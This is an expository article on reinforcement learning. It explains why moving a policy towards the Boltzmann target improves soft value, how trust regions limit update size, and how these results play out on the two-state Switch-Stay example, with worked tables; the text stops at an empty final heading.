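# Soft policy iteration and trust regions: why moving towards the Boltzmann policy improves a policy, and how far an update can safely go

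## What are soft policy iteration and trust-region methods?

Soft policy iteration and trust-region methods are two ways to improve a policy in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards how to act. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each situation. Soft policy iteration adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, and each update moves the policy towards a target distribution that favours high-value actions without ruling out the others. Trust-region methods limit how far each update moves the policy from its previous version, because the update relies on estimates made from that version's experience. The two ideas have separate origins, but later algorithms such as maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) combine them.

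### Policies, returns and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the state that comes next, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. At each step the agent draws an action from its policy π(a | s), collects the reward and moves to the next state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards,

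r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

*Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021) uses an MDP called Switch-Stay that is small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions: stay, and switch to the other state. In state 0, staying gives a reward of 1 and switching gives −1. In state 1, staying gives 2 and switching gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the agent does best to move to state 1 and remain there, despite the reward of −1 for leaving state 0, so short-term and long-term reward conflict. The same is true for any γ above 2/3. Suppose the agent starts in state 0 with the uniform policy, which stays or switches with probability ½ in both states.

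The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under the policy. For the uniform policy the two values satisfy

V(0) = ½(1 + 0.9V(0)) + ½(−1 + 0.9V(1))
V(1) = ½(2 + 0.9V(1)) + ½(0 + 0.9V(0))

and the solution is V(0) = 4.5 and V(1) = 5.5. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a now and follows the policy afterwards: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

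| State | Action | Reward | Action value Q | Advantage A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stay | 1 | 5.05 | +0.55 |
| 0 | switch | −1 | 3.95 | −0.55 |
| 1 | stay | 2 | 6.95 | +1.45 |
| 1 | switch | 0 | 4.05 | −1.45 |

The advantages in each state necessarily average to zero under the policy itself. They are misleading in state 0, where staying looks better than switching because Q is calculated for an agent that continues to act uniformly. When that agent reaches state 1, it leaves again half the time.

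One more quantity matters later. The state visitation distribution records how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to one, though some papers leave it out. Under the uniform policy, the agent starts in state 0 and is equally likely to be in either state at every later step, so d(0) = 0.1 + 0.9 × ½ = 0.55 and d(1) = 0.45. The average reward is 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. Weighting these rewards by d and dividing by 1 − γ gives 0.45/0.1 = 4.5, the same value as before.

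### Ordinary policy iteration

Policy iteration alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation computes Q for the current policy. Policy improvement then replaces the policy with the greedy one, which takes the action with the highest Q in every state. The cycle repeats until the values stop changing.

In Switch-Stay, the first greedy policy stays in both states, because staying has the higher value for each state in the table above. Its values are 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in state 0 and 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 in state 1. Given these values, switching from state 0 is worth −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17, compared with 10 for staying. The second greedy policy therefore switches out of state 0 and stays in state 1, with values 17 and 20. A third round leaves this policy unchanged, so it is optimal. With exact values, a greedy step never makes the policy worse. Here the value of state 0 rose from 4.5 to 10 to 17, even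 though the first step chose a suboptimal action there.

In large problems, exact values are usually unavailable, so a learned function, usually a neural network, estimates them from samples. Acting greedily on wrong estimates can make the policy worse. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, discuss the standard guarantee for this case. If the estimated state values are off by at most ε, the greedy policy's value can be at most 2γε/(1 − γ) lower than the old policy's. At γ = 0.9 this bound is 18ε, so the guarantee is weak. Greedy steps can also be hard to carry out. With continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, finding the best action is itself an optimisation problem, and a network with limited capacity may be unable to represent the greedy policy.

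### Entropy, KL divergence and total variation

Both alternatives to the greedy step require measuring how random a policy is, or how much two policies differ. We use two distributions over two actions as examples, p = (0.8, 0.2) and q = (0.5, 0.5), and all logarithms are natural.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

The entropy of p is 0.500 and the entropy of q is log 2 = 0.693, the maximum for two actions. A policy that always takes the same action has entropy zero.

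The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are equal. It is also asymmetric. Here, KL(p‖q) = 0.193 and KL(q‖p) = 0.223. If q gives zero probability to an action that p sometimes takes, KL(p‖q) is infinite, even when KL(q‖p) is small.

Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|, which is 0.3 in the example. With two actions, it equals the size of the change in either action's probability. Unlike the KL divergence, it is symmetric and never exceeds 1.

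These formulas apply to one state at a time. To compare whole policies, one has to average the result over states or take the worst state, and the choice of states to average over matters a good deal.

### Soft policy iteration

The soft return adds the policy's entropy to the reward at every step, with a weight τ called the temperature (many papers write α). The soft value of a state is the expected soft return from there:

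V_τ(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + τH(π(· | sₜ)) ) ], starting from s₀ = s

The soft Q-function leaves out the entropy of the current action and counts it only from the next state on:

Q_τ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V_τ(s′)]

Leaving the current state's entropy out of Q_τ(s, a) makes sense because that entropy depends on the policy's whole distribution in the state and is the same whichever action the agent draws. The state value includes it, V_τ(s) = Σ π(a | s)(Q_τ(s, a) − τ log π(a | s)).

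For the uniform policy in Switch-Stay at τ = 1, every step adds an entropy bonus of 0.693, for a discounted total of 6.93. This raises the state values from 4.5 and 5.5 to soft values of 11.43 and 12.43. Because the uniform policy is equally random in every state, all four action values rise by the same 6.24, and the gaps between staying and switching remain 1.10 in state 0 and 2.90 in state 1. When a policy is more random in some states than in others, the soft Q-function adds more to the values of actions that lead to the more random states. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, stress this difference from the older method of Boltzmann exploration, which randomises the current choice without planning to reach states where randomness will be possible later.

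Soft policy iteration keeps the two-step cycle and changes both steps. Soft policy evaluation computes Q_τ for the current policy. Soft policy improvement moves the policy towards the Boltzmann target,

B(a | s) = exp(Q_τ(s, a)/τ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This formula has a simple justification: among all distributions over actions in state s, B is the one that maximises the expected soft action value plus τ times the entropy. Only differences in Q_τ matter. In Switch-Stay the target stays with probability 0.750 in state 0 and 0.948 in state 1, where the greedy policy would stay with certainty in both. So the target leans the wrong way in state 0, as the greedy policy did, but it leaves a quarter of the probability on switching.

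The agent often cannot adopt the target exactly because its policy must come from a restricted family, such as Gaussian distributions. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) instead choose the member of the family with the smallest KL(π‖B) in each state. They proved that this step never lowers the soft value, and that with finitely many actions the cycle converges to the policy in the family with the highest soft value.

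### Trust regions

Trust-region methods limit the error from using the old policy's data to evaluate a new policy. An advantage computed under the old policy measures the effect of taking an action once and then following the old policy, and the samples come from states that the old policy visits. A new policy can act differently at every step, which changes how often it visits each state. In Switch-Stay, the uniform policy makes 45% of its discounted visits to state 1, while the optimal policy makes 90% of its visits there. Trust-region methods estimate the new policy's gain with a surrogate, which combines the new policy's action probabilities with the old policy's advantages and state visits. The surrogate is accurate for small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones, so the update maximises it only within a set of policies close to the old one, called the trust region. *Trust Region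 Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) bounds KL(π_old‖π_new), averaged over the states that the old policy visits. TRPO needs neither an entropy bonus nor a Boltzmann target.

### Where the two ideas came from

Work on soft methods began with an attempt to predict people's behaviour. Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), proposed a general method for modelling decisions when information arrives over time. A conference paper, *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010), applied it to inverse optimal control, the problem of working out from observed behaviour what the actor was trying to achieve. Many random policies can match the observations equally well, and the maximum causal entropy principle selects the one with the highest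 entropy given what the actor knew at each moment. The resulting equations already contain a soft Q-function and a policy proportional to its exponential. They are the usual equations of optimal control with the maximum over actions replaced by a smooth version, log Σ exp.

Soft Q-learning (Haarnoja and colleagues, 2017) extended these equations from small tables and simple distributions to continuous control. The algorithm estimates the optimal policy's soft Q-function directly and trains a second network to draw actions from the corresponding Boltzmann distribution, so its success depends on how well that network samples. Soft actor-critic (SAC), from 2018, instead evaluates the agent's current policy and then improves it. The actor is the learned policy, and the critic is the learned estimate of its action values. SAC approximates soft policy iteration, an exact procedure that Haarnoja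 and colleagues derived to justify SAC.

Trust-region methods grew out of the problem that a full greedy step can make a policy worse. In conservative policy iteration (Kakade and Langford, 2002), the new policy follows the greedy policy with a small probability and the old policy the rest of the time. A full greedy step is sure to help only if it picks a better action in every state, but a small enough mixing step helps as long as the greedy policy's actions are better on average over the states the old policy visits. This condition is much easier to meet.

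Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, limit the change in the data instead. Their method maximises return while bounding the KL divergence between the state-action pairs that the new policy would generate and those already observed. They worried that a policy chosen purely for its estimated return would avoid any state in which the agent had tried only bad actions, and so never find out whether good ones exist. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues introduced TRPO. They extended the guarantee of conservative policy iteration from mixture policies to arbitrary stochastic policies, then made approximations that allowed them to train neural networks to control simulated walking robots and play Atari games from screen images. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still treats the two lines of work separately, placing TRPO under policy improvement methods,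 and SAC and MPO under reinforcement learning as inference.

### Distance to the target and distance to the old policy

Soft policy iteration and trust-region methods both use KL divergence, but for different purposes that are easy to confuse. Soft policy iteration uses it to measure how far a policy is from the Boltzmann target, while trust-region methods use it to measure how far the new policy is from the old one. Chan and colleagues separate the two uses explicitly. They note that a penalty for leaving the old policy may change which target is best, but the question of how to bring the policy close to the target remains.

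In state 0 of Switch-Stay, we can infer little about one distance from the other. The old policy is uniform, the temperature is 1, and the agent considers three new policies.

| New probability of staying | KL(π_new‖B), to the target | KL(π_new‖π_old), to the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no change) | 0.144 | 0 |
| 0.75 (the target itself) | 0 | 0.131 |
| 0.25 (the target reversed) | 0.551 | 0.131 |

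Leaving the policy unchanged is perfectly safe by the trust-region measure but gains none of the available improvement. The other two policies are equally far from the old one, even when the divergence is measured in TRPO's order, so a trust region allows both or neither. Yet one of them reaches the target and the other moves well away from it. The distance to the target shows how much improvement is still available according to the old policy's values, while the distance to the old policy is relevant to how well those values, and the states they are based on, still represent what the new policy will encounter.

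## Why does moving towards the Boltzmann target improve a policy?

If an update brings the policy closer to the Boltzmann target in every state, the soft value cannot fall in any state. Within one state, τ times the KL divergence to the target exactly equals the soft value that the agent gives up by not using the target to choose its next action. The Bellman equation then extends this one-step comparison to all later steps. Below, Q_old and V_old are the soft action values and soft state values of the old policy, and B is the target built from Q_old.

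### The target is the best choice for one step

Suppose the agent is in state s and may choose any distribution π for its next action, after which it returns to the old policy. Its expected soft return is the expected action value plus τ times the entropy:

F(π) = Σ π(a)(Q_old(s, a) − τ log π(a))

Taking logarithms in the formula for the target gives Q_old(s, a) = τ log B(a | s) + τ log Z(s). Substituting this into F gives

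F(π) = τ log Z(s) − τ Σ π(a) log(π(a)/B(a | s)) = τ log Z(s) − τ KL(π‖B)

Only the last term depends on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = B, so B is the unique best choice and τ log Z(s) is the highest one-step value. Chan and colleagues derive the target the same way. The policy comes first in the divergence because F averages over the actions the agent would take. This identity does not hold for the forward KL, which puts the target first.

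When π is the old policy, F is V_old(s). In state 0 of Switch-Stay, with the uniform policy and τ = 1, log Z is 11.58 and V_old is 11.43. The difference, 0.144, is the distance from the uniform policy to the target listed in the earlier table. In state 1 they are 13.24 and 12.43, so the agent has more to gain there, about 0.81.

### Soft policy evaluation

To build the target, the agent needs Q_old. It can compute the soft Q-function of any policy π with the soft Bellman operator,

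(T^π Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[ Σ π(a′ | s′)(Q(s′, a′) − τ log π(a′ | s′)) ]

which turns one guess at the action values into another. The new guess uses the true reward and entropy for one step and relies on the old guess after that. The true soft Q-function is a fixed point: applying the operator leaves it unchanged.

Repeated application reaches this fixed point from any starting guess. To see why, apply T^π to two guesses, Q₁ and Q₂. The rewards and the log terms are the same for both and cancel. What remains is γ times an average of Q₁ − Q₂ over the next states and actions, and an average cannot exceed the largest difference, so

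max |T^π Q₁ − T^π Q₂| ≤ γ max |Q₁ − Q₂|

An operator that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor is a contraction. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point (Banach's fixed-point theorem). With γ = 0.9, 44 applications cut the error to less than 1% of its initial size.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, write this proof out for a slightly more general objective. Haarnoja and colleagues take a shortcut: they count the expected entropy of the next state as part of the reward, which reduces soft evaluation to ordinary policy evaluation. (The adjusted reward should be r + γτE[H(π(· | s′))] when the temperature is explicit. Their appendix omits the γ, which does no harm to the argument.)

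The operator is also monotone. Raising an entry of Q never lowers any entry of T^π Q, because the operator averages Q with non-negative weights. The improvement proof uses both monotonicity and contraction.

### The soft improvement theorem

Suppose that in every state s

KL(π_new(· | s)‖B(· | s)) ≤ KL(π_old(· | s)‖B(· | s))

Then Q_new(s, a) ≥ Q_old(s, a) for every state and action, and V_new(s) ≥ V_old(s) for every state.

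The proof begins with a change of policy that lasts for one action. By the identity for F, drawing that action from π_new and then returning to π_old is worth

τ log Z(s) − τ KL(π_new‖B) ≥ τ log Z(s) − τ KL(π_old‖B) = V_old(s)

So the agent loses nothing by using the new policy once, whatever state it is in. Now put this into the Bellman equation for the old policy. Since Q_old(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V_old(s′)], replacing V_old(s′) with the larger one-step value gives

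Q_old ≤ T^new Q_old

where T^new is the soft Bellman operator of the new policy. Because T^new is monotone, applying it to both sides preserves the inequality. Doing this again and again produces a chain,

Q_old ≤ T^new Q_old ≤ (T^new)² Q_old ≤ (T^new)³ Q_old ≤ …

and because T^new is a contraction, the chain converges to Q_new. Hence Q_new ≥ Q_old.

After n applications, the chain gives the value for an agent that takes action a, draws its next n actions from the new policy and then returns to the old one. Each further application delays the return by one step, which never lowers the value. In the limit the agent never returns. The claim about state values follows from the same comparison. V_new(s) = Σ π_new(a | s)(Q_new(s, a) − τ log π_new(a | s)) is at least as large as the same expression with Q_old in place of Q_new, which is at least V_old(s).

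Brown and colleagues add that if the KL divergence falls strictly in some state s′, the value of every state-action pair that can lead directly to s′ rises strictly. A full step to the target therefore raises the soft value somewhere, as long as the old policy differs from its target in at least one state.

### Partial steps, large steps and greedy steps

Haarnoja and colleagues stated the theorem for the policy that minimises the KL divergence to the target. Chan and colleagues noticed that the proof requires only that the divergence not increase in any state, and they restated the theorem accordingly. This matters in practice because a learning algorithm usually takes a few gradient steps towards the target and stops well short of it.

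In Switch-Stay, a wide range of policies satisfies the weaker condition. If the current policy is uniform and τ = 1, the new policy can stay in state 0 with any probability from 0.50 to 0.95, and in state 1 with any probability from 0.50 to 1. Every policy in this range has soft values at least as high as the uniform policy's, including those that stay in state 0 with probability above the target of 0.75.

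The greedy policy, which stays with certainty in both states, falls outside the range. Its divergence from the target in state 0 is 0.287, twice the uniform policy's 0.144. Switching to it lowers the soft value in state 0 from 11.43 to 10, because it earns no entropy bonus, but raises the ordinary value there.

The theorem also places no limit on the size of the step, because its proof doesn't use the divergence from the old policy. At τ = 0.1, for example, the target policy stays in state 0 with probability 0.99998, which is nearly as far from the uniform policy as a two-action policy can get. Staying is the wrong choice in the long run, but adopting the target in full still raises the soft value of state 0 from 5.19 to 10.00.

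A large step can change which states the agent visits, which is the concern behind trust-region methods. The change does no harm here because the new policy is at least as good a one-step choice as the old one in every state the agent might reach. This argument depends on exact values for Q_old and on the divergence falling in every state. If the values are estimates, or if the divergence rises in some states, then the states visited under the new policy and its distance from the old policy both matter.

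### Convergence to the soft-optimal policy

Values that never fall can still stay below the best possible level. For example, a policy that never changes meets the theorem's condition at every update. The values converge to the best level only if the updates make enough progress, and adopting the full target each time is sufficient.

The limit is easiest to describe with a second operator. The soft Bellman optimality operator uses the best one-step value, τ log Z, in place of the value under a particular policy:

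(T* Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[ τ log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/τ) ]

T* is also a monotone contraction with factor γ, so it has a unique fixed point Q*. No policy has a higher soft Q-function than Q*. For any policy π and any Q, T^π Q ≤ T* Q, because no action distribution has a higher soft value under Q than the Boltzmann target. Applying T* repeatedly to Q^π, the soft Q-function of π, therefore gives a non-decreasing sequence that converges to Q*. The Boltzmann policy built from Q* has Q* as its soft Q-function, so it is soft-optimal.

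Now let Q_k be the soft Q-function after k updates, and let the next policy be exactly the target built from Q_k. For that policy, T^new Q_k and T* Q_k are the same thing. The chain in the improvement proof says that Q_{k+1} ≥ T^new Q_k, and therefore

0 ≤ Q* − Q_{k+1} ≤ T* Q* − T* Q_k ≤ γ max(Q* − Q_k)

So each update multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. The policies also converge, since the Boltzmann formula is continuous in Q.

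*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) proves the same rate for soft policy iteration, which it treats as a special case of a gradient method. The rate is γ at any temperature, the same as for ordinary policy iteration. Progress is much faster close to the optimum. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) proves that the error falls at least at the rate γ until it reaches about 2τ(1 − γ)/γ², and then falls quadratically, so that each error is roughly proportional to the square of the one before.

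Switch-Stay, where the threshold is about 0.25 at τ = 1, behaves this way:

| Updates | Probability of staying in state 0 | Probability of staying in state 1 | Soft value of state 0 | Soft value of state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 11.43 | 12.43 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.948 | 16.90 | 19.69 |
| 2 | 0.374 | 0.989 | 17.73 | 20.15 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.985 | 17.76 | 20.16 |
| Limit | 0.460 | 0.985 | 17.76 | 20.16 |

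The shortfall in state 0 falls from 6.3 to 0.85, then 0.03, then about 0.0001. The first update moves the policy the wrong way in state 0, as the first greedy step did, and the second target corrects the mistake. The soft-optimal policy still stays in state 0 almost half the time because of the temperature.

Soft Q-learning also aims at Q*, but estimates it directly. *The Point to Which Soft Actor-Critic Converges* (Ma, 2023) proves that soft policy iteration ends at the same point when there are finitely many actions and the policies are softmax. The limiting policy's soft Q-function cannot exceed Q*, because Q* is the highest attainable. It cannot fall below Q* either, because the soft-optimal policy belongs to the class, and the limiting policy is at least as good as every policy in the class, a result Ma takes from Haarnoja and colleagues. According to Ma, the practical appeal is that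 the agent can alternate between evaluation and improvement instead of optimising the log Σ exp expression directly.

All of this assumes that the agent evaluates each policy exactly before improving it. Soft actor-critic takes only a few gradient steps on each of its networks at a time. *Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic* (2021) points out that the optimality results for soft policy iteration therefore do not apply to soft actor-critic. Its convergence with a fixed temperature was an open problem at that time.

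### Restricted policy classes

Haarnoja and colleagues state their convergence theorem for restricted policy classes too. Under the theorem, the final policy's soft Q-value is at least as high as that of every other policy in the class Π, for all states and actions. They say this holds "regardless of the policy parameterization". A later paper on the algorithm, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), repeats the theorem and proof unchanged.

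The claim is too strong, because the proof assumes that in every state the final policy has the lowest divergence from its target of any policy in Π. This is reasonable if the agent can choose its distribution in one state without affecting the others, for example by storing a separate mean and variance for each state. The convergence argument above then still works, with τ log Z replaced by the best one-step value that the class allows. But a neural network uses the same weights in all states, so, as Chan and colleagues note, moving closer to the target in one state may mean moving away from it in another.

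We can see what goes wrong by giving the Switch-Stay agent a single parameter: it must stay with the same probability p in both states. From the uniform policy, state 0 calls for p = 0.750 and state 1 for p = 0.948. No member of the class minimises the divergence in both, so the update in the theorem does not exist. Nor does the policy that the theorem promises:

| p | Soft value of state 0 | Soft value of state 1 |
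|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 14.71 | 16.53 |
| 0.82 | 14.93 | 17.29 |
| 0.95 | 13.35 | 18.62 |
| 0.99 | 11.12 | 19.60 |

The best p is about 0.82 for state 0 but much closer to 1 for state 1. No single p is best for both, so "the best policy in the class" is defined here only once we choose how much weight to give each state.

The improvement theorem still holds, because it compares two given policies and makes no assumption about the class they come from. But requiring the divergence not to increase in any state can stop the agent from improving further. Moving from p = 0.5 to p = 0.75 lowers the divergence in both states, from 0.144 to zero in state 0 and from 0.81 to 0.22 in state 1, so the step is safe. The new targets are 0.59 in state 0 and 0.97 in state 1. The current p lies between them, so any change that reduces the divergence in one state increases it in the other. An agent that followed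 this requirement would stop at p = 0.75, even though p = 0.82 has a higher soft value in both states.

The condition is therefore sufficient for improvement but not necessary. Chan and colleagues prove a version in which the divergence only has to fall on average over the states the new policy visits, which would permit the move to 0.82. They warn that even this version may not lead to the best policy in the class, because the reductions may shrink to zero too early.

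Ma's result does not establish the stronger claim, because it assumes that the policy class contains the soft-optimal policy, as Ma states explicitly in the slides for the paper. When each state has its own softmax distribution over finitely many actions, the class contains every Boltzmann target, so its restrictions do not matter here. For a smaller class, Ma's squeeze argument lacks its lower bound.

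### Continuous actions

Haarnoja and colleagues designed soft actor-critic for continuous actions but proved their theorems for a finite set of actions. They needed this assumption to keep the entropy bounded, since with |A| actions it lies between 0 and log |A|. For continuous actions, the entropy is an integral over a probability density instead of a sum, and it can be arbitrarily large or arbitrarily negative. For example, a Gaussian with standard deviation σ has entropy 1.42 + log σ, which is −0.88 at σ = 0.1.

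If the actions range over the whole real line and Q is bounded, then Z = ∫ exp(Q/τ) is infinite and the Boltzmann target doesn't exist. The agent could always increase its entropy bonus by spreading its actions more widely. Soft actor-critic passes its Gaussian samples through a tanh function because real actuators have limits, and this also caps the entropy from above. Very narrow policies can still have an entropy far below zero. Chan and colleagues assume that every policy in the class has finite entropy, which is true of common choices such as Gaussians with finite, non-zero variance.

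*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) covers general state and action spaces and replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty, τ KL(π‖π_ref), for departing from a fixed reference policy π_ref. The penalty cannot be negative, so the agent can no longer collect an unlimited bonus. But the penalty can still be infinite, so soft policy evaluation is a contraction only for policies whose expected penalty at the next step is uniformly bounded. With bounded rewards, the optimality operator is a contraction on all bounded functions without this restriction, because its one-step value, τ log E_ref[exp(Q/τ)], always lies between the lowest and highest values of Q.

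From this, Jhaveri and colleagues prove that the Boltzmann policy built from the fixed point is the only optimal policy. They do not analyse soft policy iteration. But a Boltzmann policy built from bounded action values always has a bounded penalty, so if the agent starts from the reference policy, it can evaluate every policy the iteration produces. The convergence argument for finitely many actions then also applies, with the same factor γ.

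Learning the values and the policy together is harder. Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch (2025), in *Convergence of an actor-critic gradient flow for entropy regularised MDPs*, study an idealised algorithm in which the actor and the critic change continuously and at different speeds. Because the penalty is unbounded in general action spaces, they first had to prove that the process does not blow up in finite time. They then proved that it converges to the optimal regularised value, assuming that a linear critic can represent the true action values. Both results depend on the difference in speed between the actor and the critic.

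*Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) deals with policy gradient methods, which follow the slope of the soft return without constructing a target. When the states and actions fit in a small table, the error of these methods after time t generally falls in proportion to 1/t without regularisation and exponentially with it. The paper extends the exponential rate to settings where states and actions may be continuous.

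### A penalty against a fixed reference policy

With a reference policy, the single-state calculation barely changes. The agent maximises the expected action value minus τ KL(π‖π_ref), and the best choice becomes

B(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Z(s)

where Q now includes the penalties from later states. The target starts from the reference policy and shifts probability towards actions with higher values. Suppose the reference policy stays in state 0 with probability 0.2 and staying is worth 1.10 more than switching. At τ = 1, the target stays with probability 0.43, compared with 0.75 under an entropy bonus. An action that the reference policy never takes has probability zero in the target too, however high its value.

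Ma sketches this version in a few lines, and Brown and colleagues prove the full set of results for finitely many states and actions. Evaluation is still a contraction with factor γ, the formula above still gives the best one-step choice, and an update still guarantees improvement if it does not increase the divergence from the target in any state. The entropy bonus is the special case where π_ref is uniform over the |A| actions. Then −KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) − log |A|, which differs from the entropy only by a constant, so the target is the same.

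The reference policy and the old policy in a trust region both enter through a KL divergence, but the reference policy stays the same throughout training. Its KL penalty is therefore part of the objective, and it changes the policy that soft policy iteration ends up with. The penalty does not restrict how far a single update can move. The improvement theorem still holds when an agent jumps from its current policy all the way to the target in one update.

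## How much does one soft update gain?

The improvement theorem guarantees that the soft value does not fall, but it gives no amount. The same divergences determine the amount exactly. Let J(π) be the expected soft return of a policy π from some fixed distribution of starting states. Then

J(π_new) − J(π_old) = τ/(1 − γ) · E[ KL(π_old‖B) − KL(π_new‖B) ], with s drawn from d_new

where d_new is the state visitation distribution of the new policy and B is still the target built from Q_old. Chan and colleagues prove this identity for any two policies with finite entropy. The policies can be far apart, and they can come from a restricted class, but the action values must be exact.

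### Adding up the one-step gains

The proof uses the one-step comparison from the improvement theorem. Write G(s) for what the agent gains in state s by drawing one action from the new policy and then returning to the old one. By the identity for F,

G(s) = τ KL(π_old‖B) − τ KL(π_new‖B)

Written in terms of rewards, the same quantity is

G(s) = E[ r(s, a) + τH(π_new(· | s)) + γV_old(s′) ] − V_old(s)

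with a drawn from the new policy. Now let the agent follow the new policy for good, starting from s₀, and add up the discounted gains γᵗG(sₜ) along the way. The old values cancel in pairs, because step t contributes +γᵗ⁺¹V_old(sₜ₊₁) and step t + 1 contributes the same amount with a minus sign. Only −V_old(s₀) is left over. The rewards and entropy bonuses add up to the new policy's soft return, so

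V_new(s₀) − V_old(s₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ G(sₜ) ]

The expected discounted number of visits to state s is d_new(s)/(1 − γ). Grouping the sum by state and averaging over starting states gives the identity.

*Tracking Drift* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in changing environments, gives a shorter proof in matrix form. It uses the equation V_new − V_old = (I − γP_new)⁻¹G, where P_new holds the probabilities of moving between states under the new policy. Each row of the inverse matrix lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state from one starting state.

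In Switch-Stay with τ = 1, the uniform policy's target stays with probability 0.750 in state 0 and 0.948 in state 1. After a full step to this target, the new policy's divergence from it is zero, so G is 0.144 in state 0 and 0.810 in state 1.

| Starting state | Discounted visits to state 0 | Discounted visits to state 1 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.95 | 6.05 | 3.95 × 0.144 + 6.05 × 0.810 = 5.47 |
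| 1 | 1.26 | 8.74 | 1.26 × 0.144 + 8.74 × 0.810 = 7.26 |

Adding these gains to the old soft values of 11.43 and 12.43 gives 16.90 and 19.69, which matches the earlier direct evaluation of the new policy. Most of the gain in state 0 comes from what the agent does after it reaches state 1.

### The gain in terms of advantages

Chan and colleagues first prove the result in a different form, which uses a soft version of the advantage:

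A_τ(s, a) = Q_old(s, a) − τ log π_old(a | s) − V_old(s)

Like the ordinary advantage, it averages to zero under the old policy. The one-step gain is then

G(s) = Σ π_new(a | s) A_τ(s, a) − τ KL(π_new‖π_old)

At τ = 0 the second term is zero, and averaging over the states the new policy visits gives Kakade and Langford's classical performance difference lemma.

The second term, the KL term, corrects the entropy bonus in the soft advantage. That bonus is calculated from the old policy's log-probabilities, but the agent will receive the new policy's bonus. The term looks like a trust-region penalty, but its weight is always τ and doesn't have to be chosen.

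The two policies from the first comparison of distances stay in state 0 with probability 0.75 and 0.25. Both are 0.131 away from the uniform policy, so they have the same correction. The average soft advantage is +0.275 for the first and −0.275 for the second, so the one-step gains are 0.275 − 0.131 = 0.144 and −0.275 − 0.131 = −0.406. The distance to the target combines the average soft advantage and the correction in a single number.

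A full step makes the new policy equal to the target B, so KL(π_old‖B) equals KL(π_old‖π_new). *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) gives the gain of a full step as τ/(1 − γ) times the average of this divergence. TRPO limits the same divergence, but averages it over the old policy's states. A full step can therefore have a large one-step gain only if it moves the policy a long way, and a tight trust region rules out such steps.

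### Why a reduction on average is necessary and sufficient

Since τ/(1 − γ) is positive and the identity has no other terms, the soft return rises exactly when the divergence from the target falls on average over the new policy's state visits. The return stays the same if that average is unchanged and falls if it rises.

The improvement theorem requires a stronger condition, that the divergence does not rise in any state. The average reduction is then non-negative for every starting state, whichever states the new policy visits. Under the weaker condition, a large reduction in one state can offset an increase in another, and states that the new policy never reaches have no effect.

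This resolves the case of the Switch-Stay agent that must stay with the same probability p in both states. At p = 0.75 the per-state condition blocked any further change, although p = 0.82 has higher soft values. Moving to 0.82 raises the divergence in state 0 by 0.065 and lowers it in state 1 by 0.164. An agent that starts in state 0 and uses p = 0.82 makes 6.18 discounted visits to state 0 and 3.82 to state 1. It therefore loses 6.18 × 0.065 = 0.40 in state 0 and gains 3.82 × 0.164 = 0.63 in state 1, so its soft value rises by 0.22, from 14.71 to 14.93.

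The condition depends on where the agent starts, because the starting state affects how often the agent visits each state. An update can raise the soft return from one starting state and lower it from another. To show that no state's value falls, we have to check the average for each starting state.

### The least that a full step can gain

After a full step, G(s) = τ KL(π_old‖B), which is never negative. The agent's first visit is to its starting state, and this visit has a discount weight of one. Every later visit adds zero or more. Hence, in every state,

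V_new(s) − V_old(s) ≥ τ KL(π_old(· | s)‖B(· | s))

Before trying the new policy, the agent can use its current policy and action values to calculate a guaranteed minimum gain. This guarantee is often far below the true gain because it counts only the first action. In Switch-Stay it is 0.144 for state 0, where the true gain is 5.47, and 0.810 for state 1, where the true gain is 7.26. The guarantee equals the true gain only if the agent never again visits a state where the old policy differed from its target.

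### How far the policy can be from the optimum

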